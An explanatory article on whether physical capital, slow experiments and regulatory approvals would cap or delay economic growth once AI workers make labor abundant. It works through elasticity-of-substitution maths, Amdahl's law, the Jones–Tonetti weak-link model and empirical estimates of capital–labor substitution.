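# Physical capital, experiments and institutions as limits on growth once AI makes labor abundant

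## What is the objection, and what would make it true?

Economists and AI researchers disagree about how fast the world economy would grow if AI systems could do most of the work that people now do. Some forecasters expect explosive growth, meaning roughly 30 percent a year or more, about ten times the recent rate. The bottleneck objection is that firms would still need factories, electricity, test results and planning permission, however many AI systems they could run, and a shortage of any of these could limit output even after labor became abundant. The dispute is partly about economic theory and partly about facts, such as how long it takes to build a power plant.

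### The argument and its critics

An AI worker is a running copy of an AI system that does work an employer would otherwise pay a person to do. A growing economy can reinvest its output in more machines and buildings but not in more people, and Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* identifies labor as probably the only major input that cannot readily grow in step with the economy. Copying AI workers removes that limit by making labor an accumulable input, one the economy can produce more of by investing. More workers also means more researchers, and since every firm can use the same idea at once, doubling all inputs should more than double output. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, calculated that growth could pass 30 percent a year even without new ideas if an AI worker cost about $15,000 in chips and power and society saved a fifth of its income. Their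 cost figure leaves out robots and rests on a guess about how much computation a human brain performs. They concede that if the brain performs ten times more than they guessed, explosive growth looks unlikely at 2023 chip prices.

The objection is that growth would still be limited by physical capital (long-lived equipment and structures such as machines, laboratories, chips and power plants) and by everything else that labor depends on. In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate with Besiroglu, the economist Matt Clancy listed raw materials, crops that need a season to grow, diseases that take years to progress, building permits, professional licenses and voters who want human judges. He argued that no single obstacle would be enough, but that together they matter. Cowen (2025), in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, gave the example of medicines: if AI multiplies good drug ideas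 tenfold, the pace of approval by the US Food and Drug Administration becomes the limit. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, used the term "weak links" for necessary tasks or inputs whose scarcity limits output however plentiful the others are. He noted that desktop computer users now have 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, built weak links into a model of the US economy in which growth speeds up only slowly.

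Erdil and Besiroglu resist the objection because they think most versions of it lack numbers. Binder (2026) also resists it in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimating that fully automated industry could double its output about once a year. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) take neither side and work out the conditions under which each would be right. The two camps' forecasts differ widely. Assuming AI could do nearly all human tasks, Clancy put the chance of a decade or more of tenfold growth at 10 to 20 percent, and Besiroglu put it at 65 percent.

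### What happens when one input grows a hundredfold

Two inputs are complements if more of one adds little unless the other also grows. A hundred extra engineers do not help much in a workshop with one lathe. Inputs are substitutes if one can replace the other, as gas heating can replace electric. Most pairs are somewhere in between, and economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. It is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs used when their relative price changes by one percent. If wages rise 10 percent relative to the cost of machines, and firms respond by using 5 percent more machines per worker, σ is 0.5. Inputs are classed as complements when σ is below one and as substitutes when it is above one.

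The standard formula that builds this in is the constant-elasticity production function:

Y = A × [ a K^ρ + (1 − a) L^ρ ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here Y is output, K is physical capital, L is labor (human and AI together) and A is the general level of productivity. The weight a is the share of total income that goes to the owners of capital when K and L both equal one, the starting point. Labor's share is then 1 − a. The exponent ρ only restates σ in a form convenient for the algebra, and is negative for complements and positive for substitutes. At σ = 1 the formula is undefined as written, and the function takes the simpler form Y = A × K^a × L^(1−a), called Cobb–Douglas.

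If the two income shares are equal and labor grows 100-fold while capital stays fixed, then at σ = 0.5 (where the exponent ρ is −1) output rises by a factor of 1/(0.5 + 0.5/100), or 1.98. Other values of σ give very different results.

| σ | Rise in output | Most that unlimited labor could give | Labor's income share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 times | 2 times | 1% |
| 0.8 | 5.3 times | 16 times | 24% |
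| 1 | 10 times | no limit | 50% |
| 2 | 30 times | no limit | 91% |

At σ = 0.5 nearly all the gain arrives early, and a second hundredfold increase in labor would add about one percent. Income shares also depend on σ. An abundant complement becomes so cheap that nearly all income goes to the owners of the scarce input, whereas an abundant substitute earns most of the income itself. So two forecasters can agree entirely about what AI systems will be able to do and still differ fifteenfold about output if one believes σ is 0.5 and the other believes it is 2.

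Choosing σ is harder than it looks in the table, because its value depends on what counts as an input. Jones and Tonetti treat tasks as complements (a car needs both its welding and its wiring) but assume that machines and people can fully replace each other within a task. As machines take over more tasks, the economy as a whole can then substitute capital for labor more easily than the σ between tasks implies.

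The effect of a scarce input also depends on whether resources can be moved from other work to relieve the shortage. Suppose AI does nine-tenths of all tasks at almost no cost and people must do the rest, with σ = 0.5 between tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu show that output could rise a hundredfold. Making most tasks nearly free raises output tenfold, and moving everyone into the remaining tenth of the work multiplies that by ten. Under harsher assumptions, with a quarter of tasks impossible to automate and σ at one-third, their framework gives only an eightfold gain, and they accept that growth might then never become explosive. But the gain from moving workers depends on people being able to change jobs. An accountant can retrain as a nurse, but retraining doesn't supply physical capital or test results, so a shortage of either may limit output more than a shortage of workers.

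### The same rule for time

When a process is slow because its steps follow one another, engineers use Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, to calculate how much faster it gets when some steps speed up. If steps that take a share p of the original time become s times faster, and nothing else changes, the whole process becomes 1/(1 − p + p/s) times faster. However large s grows, the speedup never exceeds 1/(1 − p). *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) traces the law to a 1967 paper by Amdahl and applies it to people working with AI agents. A project that spends nine-tenths of its time on cognitive labor, meaning work that a person could do at a computer, gets 9.2 times faster if that labor becomes a hundred times faster, and 10 times faster if it takes no time.

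If thinking takes up half of the project, Amdahl's law gives 1.98, the same figure as in the first row of the table. *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026) derives the law as a weighted harmonic mean, and the figures match because the production function becomes the same mean when σ is 0.5. Steps in a fixed sequence therefore behave like strong complements.

The derivation also extends to several steps with different speedups, where a small share of work left at its original speed can greatly reduce the overall speedup. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) suggests upper bounds of about 100 times for cognitive tasks and 25 times for carrying out experiments. A project divided equally between the two would finish 40 times faster. If a tenth of its original time went instead to something AI does not speed up, such as waiting for an ethics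 committee, and the rest were divided equally as before, the speedup would fall to about eight times. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, applies the law to delays of this kind, including legal agreements between universities, visas, hiring and peer review.

Amdahl's law limits how soon one project can finish, but not how many projects can run at once. Gustafson's law, a companion rule in computer science, covers using extra processors to do more work in the same time. If a drug needs six years of testing, testing a thousand drugs at once won't shorten the wait for any of them, but it will produce a thousand results in those six years. The number of results can matter more for output growth than the wait for any single drug, as long as the projects don't depend on one another's results.

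### Things to build, things to observe, permissions to obtain

The economy can build more machines, chips and power plants. AI workers can design them, operate the equipment that makes them and, with robots, build and install them. Abundant labor therefore helps relieve the shortage of capital that limits what it can produce, and the open question is the lead time between deciding to build something and being able to use it. Land and ores are an exception, since investment can improve access to them but cannot create them. Besiroglu set a test for claims that a particular resource will stop growth: the economy must depend on it, advanced technology must offer no good replacement, and even enormous effort must fail to raise its supply about tenfold.

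Experiments and trials differ because they take time to observe. A researcher who wants to know whether a treatment prevents relapse within five years has to wait five years or find an earlier sign that predicts the answer. With more labor, researchers can run many tests at once, design them better or replace some with simulation. Besiroglu expects large savings from all of these, for example from launching dozens of rocket designs at once instead of one a year. Clancy called such hopes speculative. If they fail and discoveries must come one after another, Trammell and Korinek explain, adding researchers only moves technological progress closer to a maximum speed. They add that this maximum might rise as technology improves, and that nobody yet knows by how much.

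Permits and approvals require the consent of a person or an institution. AI workers could complete an application quickly but would still have to wait for the hearing. This is the least predictable kind of limit, since a legislature can abolish a requirement quickly or keep it for decades. Besiroglu thinks the wealth at stake would create strong pressure to remove such rules, whereas Clancy expects reform to move at the speed of democratic politics. A single obstacle can also combine all three kinds of input. A drug trial needs clinics and manufactured doses, months or years of observing patients, and a regulator's decision, and more labor would shorten each part by a different amount.

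### A cap, a drag or a delay

People who call something a bottleneck may mean that it permanently caps output, that it slows growth, or that it postpones growth. Each claim needs different evidence.

A permanent cap on output requires an input that complements everything else and stays fixed forever. Even then, the ceiling may be very high. If the fixed input earns 5 percent of income, output can still rise 20-fold at σ = 0.5 and 160,000-fold at σ = 0.8, which is so high that the cap hardly matters. Natural resources are the obvious candidate, but Trammell and Korinek doubt that they will limit output so tightly in the foreseeable future. They put the resource share of income below 5 percent and see no clear rise in it.

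A drag on growth requires much less. When inputs are complements, output eventually grows at about the rate of the slowest-growing necessary input. Growth could still be explosive if that input were factories that could double every year, but not if it were housing that grows 2 percent a year. Trammell and Korinek also consider a milder case where land is fixed but σ between land and everything else is one. Growth then equals the rate of technological progress divided by land's share of income. If technology improves 1 percent a year and land's share is 5 percent, output grows 20 percent a year. The same formula gives 1.5 percent for today's economy, where the inputs that investment can expand earn only about a third of income. The fixed input keeps growth from accelerating without end, but growth is still about 13 times faster than the formula gives for today's economy.

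Critics of the objection mostly concede that there would be a delay. Binder expects slow adoption to postpone an industrial explosion but not prevent it. Trammell (2026) makes a similar argument about research in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, because a second team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing. Besiroglu goes further and argues that weak links could make the eventual acceleration sharper, because productivity rises in the automated tasks while the remaining tasks hold back output, which then jumps when those are automated too.

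A delay is harmless to the forecast of explosive growth only if it is short or if growth comes all at once afterwards. A hundredfold rise in output means growth of 58 percent a year if it takes ten years and 12 percent a year if it takes forty. The growth counts as explosive only if the rise takes less than about seventeen and a half years. Clancy's argument from accumulation is strongest here. Relieving a binding constraint, the input whose expansion would raise output most at a given moment, brings another into its place. If each new constraint takes several years to relieve and nobody started work on it in advance, a series of modest delays can spread the same hundredfold rise over half a century.

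## How much would output rise if only thinking became free?

If AI workers did all cognitive labor at no cost and nothing else in the economy changed, US output would rise by about 19 percent in the weak-link model of Jones and Tonetti. The result depends only on cognitive labor's share of income and the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Output would rise further if the people whose work AI took over moved to other jobs, if firms built more machines, or if the added cognitive labor produced better technology.

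### The weak-link model

The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because a rubber seal called an O-ring turned brittle in the cold and leaked. The accident partly inspired the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory, in which a product is worth little unless every task in making it goes right. Kremer multiplied the quality of the tasks together, so doing one task half as well halves the value of the whole product.

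*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) treats AI as the latest stage of an automation process at least 200 years old. In their model, machines take over one task after another, but the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) stays below one, so output comes to depend mostly on the tasks that people still do. Growth can still explode if machines take over all the work of producing both goods and new ideas.

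In Jones and Tonetti's model, machines and people improve at different speeds, and a firm automates a task once a machine can do it more cheaply than a person. They estimate that in US private business since 1950, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. They also calculate that if machines had kept improving but firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, at least 87 percent of productivity growth would have disappeared, because the tasks left to people would have held back everything else.

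Jones's 2026 essay applies the model to the economist's own job. A computer inverts a matrix almost instantly, but someone still has to choose the matrix and the hypothesis to test. In the version published that summer, Jones points out that US income per person has grown about 2 percent a year for 150 years, through electrification, the combustion engine and the internet. Perhaps each of these only kept growth from slowing and AI will do the same, or perhaps automating intelligence itself is different. Jones expects the next 25 to 30 years to fall somewhere between the two. (Jones has worked for Anthropic since 30 June 2026, but had finished the essay before the company made contact.) Jones also thinks weak links may bring harms sooner than benefits, because an attacker with a powerful AI could do great damage by breaking a single link, such as the financial system's software.

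### Free thinking with everything else held fixed

To find the gain from free thinking, divide all tasks into thinking, T, and the rest, R. Writing ρ for (σ − 1)/σ as before, the production function is

Y^ρ = a T^ρ + (1 − a) R^ρ

where a is the weight on thinking. In a competitive market each kind of work earns what an extra unit of it adds to output. Thinking's share of income, s, and the share of everything else are therefore

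s = a T^ρ / Y^ρ  and  1 − s = (1 − a) R^ρ / Y^ρ

Now let T grow without limit. When σ is below one, ρ is negative, so T^ρ shrinks to zero and the first term of the production function disappears. Output rises to a new level Y′, where Y′^ρ = (1 − a) R^ρ. Dividing by the old Y^ρ gives

(Y′/Y)^ρ = 1 − s

and raising both sides to the power 1/ρ gives Jones and Tonetti's result:

Y′/Y = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

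The weight a has dropped out, so the gain depends only on σ and today's income share, s. At σ = 0.5 the exponent is one and the gain is 1/(1 − s). This is the limit in Amdahl's law, except that s is a share of income rather than time. The formula no longer applies when σ is 1 or above, because the gain has no limit.

Software is a good first case because AI already writes so much of it. Jones and Tonetti put its share of US GDP at about 2 percent. Unlimited free software would then raise output by 0.9 percent at σ = 0.3, 2 percent at σ = 0.5 and 6 percent at σ = 0.75. They take the 2 percent from the accounts of the publishing industry, which includes software companies, so it leaves out programmers who work for banks or carmakers. Doubling the share would still raise output by only about 4 percent at σ = 0.5.

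The share is far larger for cognitive labor as a whole. About two-thirds of GDP goes to labor, and Jones and Tonetti suppose that half of this pays for work a person could do remotely at a computer, which makes s one third. Output then rises by a factor of 1.19 at σ = 0.3, 1.5 at σ = 0.5 and 3.4 at σ = 0.75. They prefer 0.3, citing studies of how firms substitute capital for labor and the falling share of income that computers earn. Conversable Economist's *growth effects of ai modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary of Jones's published essay, also reports a 19 percent rise in output, but with cognitive labor making up half of all inputs. The formula gives that figure at σ = 0.2, because the lower σ offsets the larger share.

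### Letting workers move and capital grow

These gains are small partly because the formula keeps R fixed. In practice many displaced office workers would look for physical work, and investors would build more machines for them to use. A simple extension shows how much this matters. Suppose cognitive labor, physical labor and capital each earn a third of income, and σ between them is 0.3, so that ρ is −7/3. If all workers earn the same wage, there are as many cognitive workers as physical ones, and moving them all doubles the physical workforce. Assume also that the newcomers are exactly as productive in physical work as the people already doing it. Output then rises by

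[ (1/3) × 2^ρ + 1/3 ]^(1/ρ) = 1.48 times

Equal productivity is a generous assumption. If the newcomers were half as productive, output would be 1.39 times its starting level. If they were equally productive and capital doubled too, both remaining inputs would have doubled, and output would be 2.38 times its starting level, twice the original 1.19.

| What happens once cognitive labor is free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
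|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else changes | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Freed workers double the physical workforce | 1.48 times | 2 times | 4.7 times |
| Capital doubles as well | 2.38 times | 3 times | 6.8 times |
| Physical labor is free too, but capital stays fixed | 1.60 times | 3 times | 27 times |

Capital could also more than double. If savers kept investing the same fraction of a larger output, capital would keep growing until it had risen by the same factor as output. With the doubled physical workforce and σ = 0.3, both would reach 2.69 times their starting levels.

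The last row of the table is the bottleneck objection applied to physical capital alone. With σ at 0.3, free labor of every kind raises output only 60 percent until someone builds more machines. After that, output rises in proportion to capital, so the rate of investment limits growth. Jones and Tonetti assume that the economy invests 20 percent of output, that capital is worth two and a half years' output and that 5 percent of it wears out each year, which together give growth of 3 percent a year. If each machine yielded 60 percent more output, the same investment rate would give 7.8 percent. At σ = 0.5 it would give 19 percent, and growth would pass 30 percent only if σ were above about 0.57. This calculation leaves out new technology and higher saving, which would speed up growth. It also treats physical AI workers as free, although the robots they need are capital.

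### Two simulations with new ideas

The thinking that becomes free would include research, and better technology can raise the productivity of every task, including the physical ones. Jones and Tonetti built a second model in which a fixed fraction of output pays for research. New ideas improve machines much more than they improve people, so machines become cheaper than people for more tasks. Firms automate those tasks, output rises, and the extra output pays for more research. But each further task is harder for machines than the last, and until firms automate it, it limits the gains from all the others.

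They ran the model with σ at 0.3 and two rates of progress. In the first simulation, AI continues past patterns, and machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth in income per person then rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the second, the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where machines improve 9.5 points a year faster than people. Growth then passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite around 2060, which is impossible in reality but means that growth in the equations accelerates beyond any limit before that date.

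Both simulations start in 2020, and each has three possible endings. If machines eventually take over every task, growth explodes. If people must always do 3 percent of tasks, growth eventually falls to about 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people improve. In the middle case, the share of tasks that people do shrinks toward zero but never reaches it. In the simulation where AI follows past patterns, the three paths are indistinguishable for 75 years, so whether some work will always need a person has almost no effect on growth this century.

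In the middle case, the outcome depends on Φ, a measure of how strongly output, research and automation reinforce one another. Growth settles at a constant rate if Φ is below one and explodes if it is above one. Jones and Tonetti get 2.06 for the computer-industry simulation and 0.95 for the other. Even with Φ at 0.95, growth eventually reaches 19 percent a year, but extremely slowly. Under their approximate formula, Φ reaches one at an automation rate of about 1.75 percent, meaning that each year machines take over 1.75 percent of the tasks people still do. They estimate the actual rate in private business at 1.7 percent.

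That estimate is less reliable than the national accounts behind the rest of the model. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far firms had automated them in each period. In their January 2026 draft, they called this the weak link in their results. When they halved the automation rate as a test in the March draft, their minimum estimate of machines' lead over people in private business fell from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

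The simulated numbers have also changed between drafts. In the January draft, automation that continues as it has in the past raises 2060 incomes 19 percent above a constant-growth path. In the March draft, the gain is 13 percent. Jones's slides from May 2026 show slightly faster growth than the March draft in the slow simulation and much faster growth in the other simulation, where it reaches 13 percent a year by 2040. Jones and Tonetti released a newer version as a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper on 23 November 2026, so the March and May figures are not their latest. In all the results up to May, growth accelerates over decades rather than years.

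### The lasting weak link is human work

The scarce input in this model is people. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that may stay with people for several decades include helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. If AI workers with robots could do all such work, nothing in the model would stop growth from exploding. Firms would turn output into machines and use them to produce more output, without waiting years to build factories or finish experiments. The bottleneck objection instead assumes that labor of every kind is abundant and something else is scarce. The model therefore supports the objection only in part. It shows that one slow-growing complement can hold back a whole economy, but it provides no evidence that physical capital, experiments or permits would be that complement.

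In the model, capital is a single pool that firms can move freely between tasks, so no particular kind of machine can run short either. In a February 2026 lecture, Jones gave the ASML machines that make computer chips and supply chains during the Covid-19 pandemic as examples of weak links. Both involve shortages of specific goods, which would not arise if firms could turn one kind of capital, such as spare trucks, into another, such as chip-making machines.

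Automation makes capital scarcer in one respect, because each time firms automate a task, they spread their existing machines over more work and have less capital for each task. Jones and Tonetti find this in the US accounts, where the effective productivity of capital in private business fell by about 1 percent a year after 1950, even though the machines themselves were improving. Faster automation would therefore need faster investment.

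### Coey's and McCluskey's criticisms

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, accepts the model as an account of past growth but doubts that it captures what is new about AI. One objection is that new ideas in the model improve machines at all tasks alike, whereas inventors would concentrate on the tasks holding output back. A related model in *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) offers some theoretical support for this. When tasks are complements, firms in that model put more of their capital into the tasks for which they have the least data. The best reply is that inventors have always had this incentive, so the historical rates in Jones and Tonetti's simulations already include its effects. Strong incentives also don't guarantee quick results. Jones gives the example of self-driving cars, which have taken more than 20 years since DARPA,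 the US defense research agency, held a robot-car race in 2005.

Coey also objects that the model treats all ideas alike, so it cannot represent AI systems that improve AI systems. This objection only partly applies to the formula for free cognitive labor, which already assumes unlimited AI productivity at every cognitive task and still gives only 1.19 at σ = 0.3. The formula does leave out what those systems might invent for the physical tasks. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another model, with a network of research fields, in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

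Another criticism is that Jones and Tonetti use parameter values from the past. One of these, ϕ, measures how existing knowledge affects the search for new ideas. They set it at −2, meaning that ideas get harder to find as knowledge grows. Coey thinks AI may raise ϕ by helping scientists retrieve and recombine earlier work. Even a modest increase, to −1.5, would lift Φ from 0.95 to 1.14 and make growth eventually explode. The model's best defense is that this explosion would be distant. Jones and Tonetti's rough formula puts it more than 300 years away if growth starts at 2 percent. AI would have to change research far more than this to matter within a few decades, and Coey concedes that the evidence so far is anecdotal.

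Coey would also add digital workers, whose numbers grow with investment, as a separate input. The model already includes something similar, since its machines can fully replace people at any task they can do. Counting AI workers separately would change the forecast only if they could do more tasks than the simulated machines or multiply faster. Finally, Coey suggests that people and machines might do the hardest tasks together, so that better machines would also make the people more productive. That would speed up growth, but human labor would remain a weak link if those tasks still needed a person.

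McCluskey (2026), on the blog Bayesian Investor, accepts the model but rejects its timetable. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI. McCluskey expects robots to match a typical person at general physical work by about 2030 and to outperform people at any supposedly hard tasks that growth requires. The economy would then grow at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest simulation. McCluskey argues that σ will stop mattering once human labor is no longer the weak link, and expects the remaining limits to be things like energy.

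If robots arrive on that schedule, the simulations based on past automation predict growth that is far too slow. McCluskey reasons from AI's rapid progress on cognitive tasks and assumes that physical tasks will follow. The history of self-driving cars is a reason to doubt that assumption. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that AI capabilities are exploding but still call growth above 10 percent "extremely unlikely" within the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline.

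The claim about σ is correct in the model only because the model has a single pool of capital. With several kinds of capital, σ would still matter after no human tasks remained. If electricity were scarce and robots plentiful, output would depend on how easily firms could substitute robots for electricity, and at σ = 0.3 the extra robots would add little.

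## How easily have machines and workers replaced each other?

The 19 percent gain from free cognitive labor depends on an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.3, which Jones and Tonetti chose partly on the basis of studies of capital and labor. The main recent estimates from such studies fall between 0.3 and 0.7, which implies that capital and labor are complements, although a few well-known estimates exceed one. All of these estimates come from economies where labor was scarce, so they may not apply well to an economy where labor is abundant.

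### How economists estimate σ

Economists estimate σ by comparing changes in the mix of inputs with changes in their prices. The difficulty is that new technology changes the mix too, as the standard equation shows:

growth of K/L = σ × growth of W/R + (1 − σ) × (growth of A_L − growth of A_K)

Here W is the wage, R is the yearly cost of using a unit of capital, and A_L and A_K are the productivity of labor and of capital. Nobody can observe A_L or A_K directly.

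Estimates of σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, depend heavily on assumptions about technology. In the US private sector between 1987 and 2021, capital per unit of labor grew 1.7 percent a year, while wages grew 0.9 percent a year relative to the cost of capital, according to Young (2025) in *Cointegrated Factor Augmenting Productivity Growth and Task Based Technical Change*. If labor and capital became more productive at the same rate, these figures imply a σ of about 1.9. They also fit a σ of 0.5 if labor's productivity grew 2.5 percentage points a year faster than capital's. In 1978 Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez proved that σ cannot be determined from data on output, inputs and what the inputs earn alone. Researchers must either assume something about how technology changed or find differences in wages that are unrelated to technology.

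Published estimates are also biased upward. Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies and found an average σ of 0.9 when each study counted equally. A negative σ makes little sense in theory, so researchers who get one tend to try another method, but they have no similar warning when an estimate is too high by the same amount. Without this selection, imprecise estimates would scatter evenly around the precise ones, but in the published studies they are higher on average. By one calculation, positive estimates were six times as likely as negative ones to be published.

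Most of Gechert and colleagues' corrections for publication bias lower the average to about 0.5. To reach 0.3, the figure that Jones and Tonetti cite, they also had to favor comparisons between industries over comparisons between countries, where differences in efficiency can distort the link between wages and capital. They also favored studies that use the cost of capital over those that look only at wages. The resulting 95 percent confidence interval ends at 0.6, well below one. Both preferences are reasonable, but a reader who accepts only the correction for publication bias should use 0.5.

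### Evidence from factories and industries

Oberfield and Raval (2021), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, avoided much of the problem with technology by comparing US factories in places with different wages. They assumed that machines cost about the same across the country, so factories in high-wage areas have more reason to use them. Using census data on more than 180,000 plants in each survey year from 1987 to 2007, they found that σ within a typical plant was between 0.3 and 0.5. High local wages might themselves result from better technology, so they also used wage differences that came from the local climate or from growth in industries outside manufacturing, and the results barely changed.

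An economy can also replace workers with machines without any plant changing its methods. When wages rise, plants that rely heavily on machines gain a cost advantage and take business from the others. Oberfield and Raval therefore calculated σ for a whole industry as a weighted average of the responses within and between plants. In 1987 the response within plants averaged 0.43. The response between plants was about 2.9, but its weight was only about 0.1 because plants in the same industry used similar mixes of capital and labor. The weighted average was 0.9 × 0.43 + 0.1 × 2.9, or 0.68. With shifts between industries included, σ for US manufacturing was 0.72 in 1987 and 0.54 in 2007.

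Young's own estimate covers more of the economy, with data on 61 private industries, but it needs a stronger assumption to separate substitution from technology: that unexpected changes in the productivity of capital, labor and purchased materials were unrelated to one another. The best-fitting version of the model put σ at about one half. Young concedes that believing the exact figure takes some faith. He also cites a survey of 77 US studies that found values from 0.45 to 0.87 plausible.

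Oddly, estimates as low as 0.5 imply that the measured productivity of capital fell between 1987 and 2021, because labor and capital could both have become more productive only if σ exceeded 1.38. The more likely explanation, which Jones and Tonetti also give, is that automation spreads machines over more tasks. Official statistics could instead be missing much of the growth in productivity, but at σ = 0.5 that growth would have had to be 1.2 percent a year from 2004 to 2021 instead of the measured 0.3 percent, and Young finds so large an error implausible.

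### Why some estimates are above one

In 2014, Karabarbounis and Neiman estimated σ at 1.25 by comparing how the price of capital had changed across countries. Piketty's estimate of the same year was between 1.3 and 1.6, according to Oberfield and Raval. Both were trying to explain why labor's share of income had fallen. Karabarbounis and Neiman argued that capital goods had become cheaper and that firms had bought more of them in place of labor. Cheaper capital goods lower labor's share only if σ is above one, and raise it if σ is below one.

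Oberfield and Raval explain the same decline with a low σ. Labor's share of income in US manufacturing fell from about 73 percent in 1970 to 55 percent in 2011. They attribute the fall to changes, including automation and offshoring, that reduced the demand for labor at any given wage. Cheaper capital tended to raise labor's share, but too weakly to offset these changes.

The factory evidence deserves more weight because it does not depend on any theory of why labor's share fell. In the meta-analysis, comparisons between countries also tend to give estimates about 0.2 higher than comparisons between industries. Correcting for this would lower the estimate of 1.25 only to about one, so it cannot explain the whole disagreement.

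The answer may also depend on the kind of capital. Using data on nine European countries from 1996 to 2020, Jerbashian found in *On the elasticity of substitution between labor and ICT and IP capital* that information technology and intellectual property substituted for labor, with σ above one, while traditional capital complemented it. AI systems belong in the first group. If they follow the same pattern, they could replace many workers and still depend on factories and machines as much as the workers did.

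### The income share of computers

Computers provide another test, because they have become abundant much faster than any other input. If they complement other inputs, their share of income should have fallen. Jones and Tonetti report that computers' share of income in US private business rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the internet boom of the late 1990s. It has since fallen to 3.0 percent, while computing power has soared. They conclude that the elasticity of substitution, σ, is below one.

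The direction of the change supports them, but its size suggests a σ above 0.3. In the constant-elasticity formula, the ratio of computers' income to all other income is proportional to the relative quantity of computing raised to the power (σ − 1)/σ. If effective computing power has grown only a hundredfold relative to other inputs since 2000, computers' share would have fallen from 4.3 percent to about 0.0001 percent at σ = 0.3. With the same growth in computing, a fall to 3.0 percent would imply a σ of about 0.93.

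Jones and Tonetti's model can account for the difference. Better computers lower the share of income paid for the tasks they already do, but firms also give computers new tasks, which raises the share paid to computers. A σ of 0.3 describes how poorly one task replaces another, and 0.93 describes the combined effect of cheaper computing and new uses for it. A forecast of AI's effect over several decades is too pessimistic if it sets σ at 0.3 and fixes the list of tasks, because it leaves out new uses. Computers are only one kind of capital, and the figure of 0.93 does not show how easily labor could replace a furnace or a power line.

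### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, William Nordhaus (2017) looked for signs that computers were already beginning to free economic growth from its usual limits. He defined a singularity as the point at which growth passes 20 percent a year. In his model, labor is fixed and information capital, such as computers and software, improves rapidly. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two, is above one, the economy relies more and more on information capital and growth accelerates without limit. In a simulation with σ at 1.25 and capital improving 10 percent a year, growth took about 70 years to become explosive.

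Nordhaus then checked US data for six signs of such an acceleration.

| Sign | Finding in US data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| σ between capital and labor above one | Close to one, and possibly on either side | Ambiguous |
| Faster productivity growth | 1.0 percent a year in 2000–2014, well below the 1950s peak | Negative |
| Rising income share of capital | Up almost 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Positive, but about 2100 at the earliest central estimate |
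| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | Ratio of capital to output falling slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital becoming a larger part of all capital | Rising, especially intellectual property | Positive, but more than a century away |
| Hidden gains from computers appearing as faster productivity growth in other industries | No broad acceleration through 2014 | Negative |

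These results come from a draft of the article Nordhaus published in 2021. Later work on publication bias would change the first result from ambiguous to negative. The third result is weaker evidence for a singularity than it appears, since Oberfield and Raval showed that capital's share can rise while σ stays below one.

The dates in the table are less informative than the findings. Nordhaus obtained the dates by extending past trends until capital's share of income, or information capital's share of all capital, reached 80 percent. In the simulation, however, growth stays modest for decades and then rises steeply, so the tests can detect an acceleration that has begun but are poor at predicting when one will begin. They also could not reflect AI systems that did not exist in 2014.

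A newer project, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, follows Nordhaus's six signs over time and scores them by fixed rules. The lab cautions that its indicators can be consistent with a takeoff without proving that explosive growth is coming. Its director, Erik Brynjolfsson, estimated that US productivity rose about 2.7 percent in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4 percent over the past decade. He thinks the benefits of earlier AI investment are starting to appear but wants several more periods of growth before calling it a trend (Fortune, 2026). In July 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) still saw only limited signs of a broad transformation in output and jobs data, although financial markets had reacted strongly to AI news.

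### Would σ be higher with abundant AI workers?

All the estimates of σ come from fairly small changes or differences in prices. No US region has had wages near zero, and no industry has had a hundred times its usual number of workers. The production function assumes that σ stays the same however far the mix of inputs moves, while Young's method assumes this only within the range of the data. The assumption matters a great deal because output is sensitive to σ. With equal income shares and fixed capital, a hundredfold increase in labor multiplies output by 1.35 if σ is 0.3 and by 3.7 if σ is 0.7, and both values are within the range of the main estimates.

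Firms also have more options when they have time to replace their equipment. In the meta-analysis, studies that explicitly measured short-run responses gave values about 0.4 lower than long-run studies. When Oberfield and Raval followed the same plants over time, they found a σ of 0.21 at first and 0.34 eventually. Their higher figures for manufacturing as a whole also include business moving between plants, and plants opening and closing. Lasting changes in wages may also affect what people invent, which in their model moves σ closer to one but never above it. The lowest estimates are therefore best suited to the first years after AI labor becomes abundant, when firms still have machines and buildings designed for scarce workers.

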